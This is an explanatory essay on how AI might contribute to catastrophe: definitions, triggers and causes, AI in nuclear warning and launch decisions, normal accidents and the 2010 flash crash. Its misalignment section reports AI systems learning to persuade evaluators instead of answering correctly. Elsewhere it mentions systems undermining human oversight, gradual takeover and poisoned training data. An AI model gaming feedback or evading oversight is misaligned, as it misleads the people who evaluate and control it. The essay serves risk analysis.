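# How an AI Catastrophe Might Happen: Nuclear Escalation, Accident, Gradual Loss of Control or Collapse from Natural Causes

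## What counts as a catastrophe, a trigger and a cause

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what form a catastrophe would take. Some expect AI to contribute to a nuclear war, for instance by giving leaders a false warning in a crisis. Others worry about an accident, or about a system acting where nobody can stop it in time. Others expect a slower process, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes how many smaller harms caused by AI could weaken society until a shock brings it down. Some people think nature is the greater danger, whether through an asteroid, a volcano, a pandemic or a damaged climate.

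These positions conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters use words such as "catastrophe", "cause" and "sudden" in different senses.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is harm on a worldwide scale, such as the death of a large share of humanity, from which recovery may still be possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The death toll is a poor guide to which has happened. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed tens of millions of people worldwide, but societies recovered, so by most definitions it was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves gives an example of an existential catastrophe without extinction in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), in which an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take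 permanent control of the world. Such a regime might kill fewer people than the influenza did, but most people born afterwards would live badly under it.

There is no agreed number of deaths at which a disaster becomes a global catastrophe, so two forecasts of "catastrophe" can differ widely just because they use different thresholds. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify and that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion would not, and saw no need to fix a cut-off in between. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a global catastrophe as the loss of 25% of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. With roughly eight billion people alive, that means two billion deaths, 200 times the Institute's figure,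 and the 1918 influenza would fall far short of it. Kemp and colleagues admit that the number is partly arbitrary. They chose 25% to represent a loss without precedent, and they use 10%, which has precedents, for a lesser category they call global decimation.

Definitions of existential catastrophe also vary. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. The definitions that Congress added to the U.S. Code in 2022 are narrower, restricting "existential risk" to human extinction. Extinction is also very hard to cause. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

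Calling a catastrophe irreversible requires a forecast, which complicates the definition of an existential catastrophe, as Greaves explains. If it is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, people living under the world dictatorship could never be certain that they had suffered one, because the regime might still fall. Greaves leans towards a definition based on expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. On that definition, the takeover counts as existential if it lowers the expected value of the future about as much as early extinction would, even if the regime turns out to be short-lived.

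### Triggers and underlying causes

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb nationalist, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. A month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised to support Serbia. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France was allied with Russia. Within a week of that declaration Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war.

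The assassination was the trigger, the event that sets off a catastrophe at a particular moment. The alliances were an underlying cause, a lasting condition without which the trigger would have done limited harm. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the world without each. Without the alliances, Austria-Hungary might still have attacked Serbia over the murder, but the result could have been one more Balkan war. If the murder had not happened, the alliances would have stayed in place for the next crisis. They were not enough by themselves to cause a general war, since they had already lasted through the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913 without one. Historians still argue about how much the alliances mattered compared with arms races, mobilisation plans and the choices ministers made that July.

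The distinction between a trigger and a cause affects how we try to prevent a catastrophe. Stopping Princip would have removed one trigger, but loosening the alliances would have made many triggers less dangerous.

Whether something counts as a trigger or an underlying cause depends partly on where the account begins. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys an electricity network and leaves the population exposed to a deadly heat wave. The heat triggers the deaths and the broken network is the underlying cause, but an earlier trigger, the cyclone, broke the network. They use "latent risk" for a danger that is dormant under one set of conditions and active under another, and "societal fragility" for the potential of smaller damage to spiral because of weaknesses in society and bad responses to it.

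Almost anything can look like a cause if one follows the chain back far enough. Greaves imagines helping a stranger across the road. The small delay changes which people are later born, and a century later, by a route nobody could have predicted, a permanent dictatorship results. Greaves thinks one could accept the odd result that helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe, but also considers counting only causal chains that would survive small changes in the starting conditions. The alliances of 1914 come closer to meeting that condition than Princip's shot does, since more than one quarrel could have drawn the same states into war.

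### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and works out and carries out the steps itself. For example, a system that books a flight, pays for it and finds another if the airline cancels is an agent, while a chatbot that only lists flights is not much of one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its ability to plan, to adapt during tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and to act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

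*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic AI systems, offers no strict definition of an agent and treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent if it can reach a goal without precise instructions, if its actions affect the world with little human mediation, if it acts as though it were pursuing an objective, and if it makes and carries out long plans.

An unsupervised system is one that acts in the world without anyone able to notice and stop its actions in time. An agent whose owner approves each payment is supervised. If the same agent makes thousands of payments an hour, the owner may keep the formal right to object but have no practical chance to use it.

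A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It could still navigate, but it had learned to go to that location instead of collecting the coin.

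Experts disagree about whether such a system really has goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant blamed harm on human values "imprinted into the model" and denied that AI has goals of its own. Another was willing to say that a system has a goal whenever it takes harmful actions outside human intention, even if it works very differently from a person. Behaviour is what matters for judging danger, and the coin agent went to the wrong place whether or not we say it had a goal.

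Misalignment alone does not cause a catastrophe. The coin agent was misaligned but harmed nobody. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would also require the system to be capable of undermining human control and to be deployed with the access to do so. A decision to connect a misaligned system to a power grid could be an underlying cause of a catastrophe that happened years later.

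Not every AI catastrophe requires misalignment. In *Paths to failure*, O'Connell, Ishan and colleagues describe an accident in which an AI-controlled hacking attack destroys most networked infrastructure and civilisation collapses. They think this could happen with a system that is neither misaligned nor beyond control.

### Four questions that people run together

Catastrophes differ in how fast the harm arrives, how many causes it has, whether a person or a machine takes the fatal step, and whether people can recover. Knowing one of these tells us very little about the others.

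How fast a catastrophe unfolds is a poor guide to whether societies will recover. The 1918 influenza spread around the world within months and societies recovered, while a world dictatorship might take decades to assemble and never end. Speed is also a poor guide to the number of causes, because a harm with many causes can still arrive quickly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, minor failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain, where a small disruption could set off a rapid collapse of the whole.

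Humans or AI may take the fatal step alone, but O'Connell and colleagues also point to combinations of the two, such as a company or state in which humans supply the goals and AI supplies exceptional skill at hacking or military strategy. If a president orders a nuclear launch because a machine has wrongly reported an attack, a human takes the fatal step, so a law reserving that decision for humans would not prevent the launch. In a slow decline, there may be no fatal step.

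Whether humanity recovers from a disaster depends on the state of the world as well as on the disaster itself. Kemp and colleagues warn that climate change could leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war, because damage that is manageable in stable times becomes dire during a recovery. A war that would be a global catastrophe in stable times could therefore be an existential one if the world were already weakened.

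In their usual forms, the five views answer the four questions as follows. Each has variants that would change an entry.

| View | Speed of the harm | Number of causes | Who takes the fatal step | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear escalation | Hours for the strikes, years for the effects on climate and food | A few: a political crisis, plus a false warning or bad advice | Usually a person, perhaps relying on a machine | Possible; in doubt after an all-out war |
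| Accident or unsupervised system | Hours to months | Sometimes a single fault | A machine, or a person who did not foresee the result | Ranges from repairable damage to extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | Years to decades | Very many ordinary decisions | Often nobody in particular | Possible early on; perhaps not later |
| Accumulated smaller harms | Years of weakening, then a quick collapse | Many, interacting | Anyone or anything: the trigger may be modest | None, if the hypothesis is right |
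| Natural or environmental collapse | Moments for an asteroid, decades or longer for the climate | One large event, or several stresses together | Nobody, or for climate change many people at once | Likely in milder cases; in doubt in the worst |

Other researchers divide the subject differently. Chin examines six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Chin selected the first three because AI companies already test their models for relevant abilities. O'Connell and colleagues use two scales, how independently AI acts and whether one system or several hold power, and they count a nuclear war that AI causes inadvertently as one kind of accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which systems undermine oversight, from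 a passive form in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control fades. Chin remarks that the groupings in this literature seem fairly subjective, and none of them, including the five views, should be read as a list of mutually exclusive futures.

This is especially true of "sudden" and "gradual", which can describe different stages of one catastrophe. The alliances behind the First World War took decades to form, the crisis of 1914 lasted about five weeks and the war went on for four years. A nuclear war would begin with strikes that were over in hours, and soot in the atmosphere would then slowly alter the climate. Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes a slow build-up, but it also ends with an abrupt collapse. O'Connell and colleagues describe a company or state whose leaders depend on AI a little more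 each year until they are figureheads. Someone who noticed only when the leaders tried and failed to overrule the AI would call that takeover sudden.

Two people can therefore agree on the whole sequence of events and disagree only about which stage to call the catastrophe. Their disagreement is about more than words if one of them thinks the sudden stage could happen without the slow one, or that the slow stage need not lead to a sudden one. Gradual disempowerment differs in that it needs no sudden stage; people could lose their influence for good without losing it on any particular day.

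## How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Each needs a nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system, which consists of the sensors, networks and procedures it uses to detect an attack and order the use of its own weapons. AI could add errors to that system, rush the people who run it, or make a government fear that an enemy could destroy its weapons before it can use them. A government might also hand part of the launch decision to a machine, though specialists disagree about whether any would.

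Much of the danger comes from how little time leaders would have to decide. A missile from a Russian silo would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that or less. Because missiles in silos are easy targets, the United States and Russia both keep the ability to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This would save the missiles from a real attack, but ballistic missiles can't be recalled, so a president who launched on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. If a false alarm did trigger a war, the readiness to launch on warning would be an underlying cause.

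### From the sensor to the launch order

Governments keep the exact procedures secret. Public accounts of the American system give roughly these times for an attack by long-range missiles:

| Step | What happens | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines; ground radars track the missiles later in flight | About 1 minute for the satellites |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the data show a real attack | 2 to 5 minutes |
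| Advice | Commanders brief the president and set out the options | 5 to 10 minutes, including the decision |
| Decision | The president chooses an option or chooses to wait | Included above |
| Transmission | A coded order goes out and crews launch | 2 to 5 minutes for missiles in silos, longer for submarines |

Sensors can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated software to detect and track launches. A machine-learning system would go further and learn what an attack looks like from examples, but nobody has examples of a full nuclear attack. A system that does well in simulations may therefore struggle in real operations, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.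 An enemy could also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, and the fault might stay hidden until a crisis.

Judging whether a launch is a threat requires knowledge that sensors do not supply. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Software that recognised rockets perfectly would have raised the same alarm, because there was a rocket. Agahi argues more generally that AI may be good at detecting launches and still lack the political and military context to tell whether one is a threat.

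An officer who has that context may still fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias is likely to be strong in a warning centre, where the officer has a few minutes and often cannot examine the raw data. The RSIS commentary adds that a model's recommendation can look more objective than a colleague's opinion.

AI could also shape the advice that reaches the president, by drafting the options or summarising the intelligence behind them. The order in which ideas arrive matters whoever supplies them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, notes that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the early days, but they had nearly two weeks and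 later dropped them. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

New weapons may further shorten the time for a decision. Boost-glide weapons, such as Russia's Avangard, steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them later. The AI Frontiers commentary attributes some of this ability to AI-enabled navigation and control, and estimates that such weapons cut the time to verify an attack and choose a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. During the Cold War, a submarine close to the coast could already leave a president with about as little time.

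Machine speed also matters long before anyone considers a nuclear launch. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, using AI to help track them and assign them to strikes. A nuclear-armed state losing such a campaign could face defeat within days and have little time to negotiate. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by builders of the first atomic bombs, held a roundtable for more than 60 specialists. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels moves slowly and with more restraint.

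Hackers could cut the communication links that carry a leader's orders to missile crews, or feed false data into the sensors that warn of an attack. AI makes software flaws easier to find, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Attackers could also cause a nuclear crisis without meaning to, because some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. If one side disables a satellite to win a conventional battle, the other may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming and that it must launch while it still can. This is called inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side's actions make a conflict more violent in a way it did not intend.

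### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

A state that expects some of its weapons to survive an attack can wait when a warning is doubtful. Submarines and missiles on trucks give it that confidence because they are hard for an enemy to find. AI could weaken that confidence by searching satellite images for launchers, or by combining faint signals from many underwater sensors to detect submarines. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a state which fears losing its hidden weapons may feel compelled to use them first.

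To disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, an attacker has to find almost all of its weapons at about the same time. Suppose the opponent has ten submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 35%. If AI raised the chance for each to 99%, the chance of destroying all ten would rise to about 90%. The attacker would still face about a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation, which few governments would accept. But the defender's chance of keeping at least one weapon would fall from about 65% to about 10%, giving it far more reason to launch on warning.

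There is no public evidence that any state can track all of a major rival's submarines. The sea is large and noisy, and a state that feels exposed can build quieter submarines, use decoys or deploy more warheads. But a state may still fear that its submarines can be tracked, because a rival's skill at analysing data, unlike its number of ships and missiles, is very hard to measure from outside. In the 1950s many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither gap existed, but the AI Frontiers commentary holds that both beliefs contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Better tracking is more threatening to a state with a small arsenal, such as China, which has about 600 warheads compared with roughly 3,700 in the American arsenal.

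### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

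The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had been far from certain. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

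Petrov stopped a false report at the assessment step, before it reached people with less knowledge of the system and less time. Popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war single-handedly, but he had no authority to launch, and if he had reported a real attack, his superiors and the Soviet leadership could still have doubted it.

An automated system's response to the same data would have depended on its rules. If its designers had programmed it to launch whenever the satellites reported an attack with high reliability, it would have launched. If they had required radar confirmation, it would have correctly waited, and such a rule needs no AI. A machine-learning system's response is harder to predict. It might have recognised the reflections if its training data had included similar ones. But the false alarm occurred because the Soviet designers had not allowed for sunlight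 at that angle, and a system trained only on what they had foreseen could have classified the reflections as missiles with high confidence.

Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles relied on what he thought an American president would do. Programmers could turn that reasoning into a rule that treats very small attacks as probable errors, but an enemy who learned of the rule could begin an attack with five missiles aimed at the capital. A person can also be fooled in this way, but an enemy with a copy of the software might test it thousands of times in advance, which is impossible with a person's judgement.

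Today a more likely arrangement is that an officer receives a machine's assessment and decides whether to pass it on. An officer whose system had been right for ten years would have fewer reasons to distrust it than Petrov, whose system was new.

### The case for better warning

AI could also prevent false alarms like Petrov's. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms manufacturer, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other systems could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or detect when a sensor is producing strange readings. Detecting strange readings might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show nonexistent Soviet missiles. In 2026, the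 Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for a system to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts might miss.

Reducing false alarms does not reduce the risk of war by the same proportion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each day of a severe crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a real attack. The sensors detect 99% of real attacks and also give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

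(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 10,000, the same calculation gives about 50%. Leaders would then be right to take each alarm more seriously, but they would also be more likely to act on the remaining false ones. If they would have acted on 1% of false alarms under the old system, the daily chance of a mistaken launch was 1 in 100,000. With false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would still double if leaders acted on 20% of them, but it would halve if they acted on 5%.

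The benefit of better warning depends on how leaders use it. A state with secure submarines can use AI mainly to discard false alarms, because it could still retaliate if it recognized a real attack a few minutes late. A state that relies on launching its silo-based missiles before they are destroyed has a stronger incentive to act on every credible alarm.

Acting on assessments without checking the intelligence behind them is dangerous in conventional war too. Agahi cites the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. The American military was using AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and identify targets. Checking a target in such a campaign can take longer than the entire warning time for a nuclear attack.

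### Would a government let a machine launch?

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. There is no training data from nuclear war, and nobody knows how to make AI reliably resist an enemy who manipulates its inputs. Political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, are also unlikely to give up the most important decision of their lives. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch. Armed forces have little need for AI to make this decision. AI helps them find small, moving targets in a conventional war, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance. None of the more than 9,000 requests for AI projects that the Chinese military published concerned nuclear decisions. On this view, the danger is that AI could mislead, frighten or rush the leaders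 who decide.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate a nuclear launch, but identify a reason why some might. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The threat becomes more believable if the leader has handed the decision to a machine and can no longer back down.

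A simple model shows why a small change in belief could matter. Let *p* be the target's estimate of the probability that defiance leads to a nuclear strike, *L* the loss from that strike and *V* the value of what the target would give up by yielding. A target that weighs only these things yields when *p* × *L* is greater than *V*. If the strike would be 100 times worse than yielding, the target should yield once *p* passes 1%, so the machine could succeed even if a launch still seemed unlikely.

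To test the idea, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some were told that Russian leaders would decide whether to launch, and others that an automated system would launch if Russian sensors detected an intervention. Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat than the human one, and members of parliament were nine points more likely to support backing down when the threat was automated.

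These effects are modest, and the parliamentary result is hard to interpret. The automated threat made members of parliament readier to yield, although on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. If the sample was split evenly between the two versions, a nine-point difference would amount to only about five people. Respondents also knew that the automated system existed because the survey told them. A real government would have to convince its enemies without showing them the code, and would have strong reasons to bluff.

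History supports parts of both positions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders. If the system detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a more junior officer at its controls. This kept a person in the process, but it shows that leaders will give up control in advance in case they are killed or cut off. President Eisenhower also gave up some control, without a machine, when he authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. The argument that leaders guard their power is strong for decisions they expect to be alive to make, but weaker for retaliation after their deaths. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American defence writers, have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

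A state could build a modern version of Dead Hand despite the lack of training data, because the system could follow fixed rules, as the original did. It could use machine learning instead, but would then be harder to understand. Either kind could malfunction or be hacked. A threat that no person can stop is more believable, but it also means that no one can stop a launch triggered by a false alarm. Governments in a strong position have little reason to accept that risk, but one that was losing a war or expected an attack on its leadership might.

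### What governments have agreed

United States law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, under section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. On 16 November 2024, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries should "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy of human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions.

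The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This goes further than the Biden–Xi statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that these systems will not autonomously initiate such decisions, but it does not bind any state.

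The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

These votes are weak evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch. According to the RSIS commentary, the United States, France and the United Kingdom objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter among themselves first, and Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond NC3. The American government had also become more hostile to international rules on military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN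 Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the 2025 successor, arguing that the later resolution could lead to centralised global control of the technology.

India told a UN disarmament debate in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

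The United States and China had meanwhile resumed top-level talks. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Presidents Trump and Xi met again on 19 November around the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

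Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, but it is also vaguer, since it does not define a major operation or specify what the human must do. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

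Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it sets no timetable and does not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

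### What a human in the loop can prevent

A system has a human in the loop if it needs a person's approval before it acts. This requirement works well against some of the dangers but does little about others.

| Danger | Does human approval of the launch prevent it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Automated retaliation | Yes, if the person can refuse and the state obeys the rule | Ways to convince other states that the rule is real |
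| False alarm | Sometimes, if the person has independent evidence | Confirmation by a different type of sensor |
| Automation bias | No; the person is the one who makes the error | Training with deliberate machine errors; showing the raw data |
| Machine speed | Only if the person has time to think | Forces that can survive an attack, so that leaders can wait |
| Cyberattack on NC3 | Partly; a person may notice, or may see only false data | Separate networks and backup communications |
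| Tracking of hidden weapons | No; a well-informed leader may still choose to launch first | Decoys, quieter submarines, limits on arsenals |

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments or have so little time that they must rely on AI to keep up. It wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that engineers had tested a technology adequately and that it would mostly behave as designed. Reviewers of AI would have to check those assumptions and examine intelligence analysis and targeting as well as the launch system.

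The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing officers and AI together under realistic conditions, including false alarms and attempts to deceive the system. It also recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, and requiring a new review before a tool moves closer to the launch decision. Otherwise, software that an agency bought to sort images could gradually become a source of advice in a crisis without anyone deciding that it should.

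Another proposal is for nuclear-armed states to set a maximum annual probability of accidental launch and allow AI into NC3 only if the whole system, including its human operators, stays below it. Regulators use similar targets for nuclear power. In the United States, one such target for reactors is a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year. If the risk of accidental launch were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 0.5%. At 1% a year, it would be 39%.

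A ceiling on risk would apply to human and machine errors alike, and would permit AI that made the system safer. But the risk is hard to estimate. Reactor engineers have decades of records on pumps, valves and operators, while the records of nuclear warning systems are mostly secret. There has also never been an accidental nuclear war to learn from, and nobody can measure how often a president would believe a false alarm. Rival states could not check one another's estimates. A government could still privately compare the risks of two designs for its own system, since it may be possible to show that one is safer without knowing exactly how dangerous either is.

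## How an accident or an unsupervised system could cause a catastrophe

AI could cause a disaster that nobody planned in two different ways. In an accident, no person or machine is trying to cause harm, as with the Soviet false alarm of 1983. A misaligned system, however, does harm while pursuing a goal. Good engineering and careful procedures can make accidents rarer, but a system pursuing its own goal may search for ways around these safeguards.

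### Normal accidents

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

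None of these faults was serious alone. Charles Perrow, who studied the accident for a presidential commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems make such combinations unavoidable because they are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little room to stop or try something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely stops the others from teaching. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it could fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

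Extra safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted after a piece of metal that its builders had added for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow a fixed procedure immediately because it is tightly coupled, and an organisation can't easily demand both.

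Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, instead studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the flight decks of US Navy aircraft carriers, where dangerous work had gone on for years with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" got around Perrow's dilemma by following a strict hierarchy in routine work but handing authority, at busy or dangerous moments, to whoever knew most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. The organisations also trained constantly, checked one another's work and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

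This research shows that good organisations can make accidents much rarer, which is compatible with Perrow's claim that even good ones cannot eliminate them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

AI companies would struggle to copy the safety practices of aircraft carriers. American naval aviation became safe after losing many planes, more than 700 of them in 1954 alone, and crews now rehearse with equipment that changes slowly. AI companies replace their models every few months, and nobody fully understands how a new one works. People can also learn from an accident only if it is small enough to survive.

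### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can together cause a crisis even if each works as its designers intended. At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that track the S&P 500 index of American shares. The company had set its software to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

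Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This trading raised the volume, so the investment company's software sold faster, even though there were fewer and fewer real buyers. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

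At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers had time to return, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. But the disorder had already spread to individual shares, because many firms' automated systems had stopped trading when prices began to move strangely. Some shares in large companies sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, before recovering most of the loss that afternoon. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

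Some people dispute how much the investment company's order mattered. The exchange said it was too small a share of trading to have caused the crash, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with orders he never meant to complete. But he did this to make a profit, and there is no sign that anyone intended to cause a crash.

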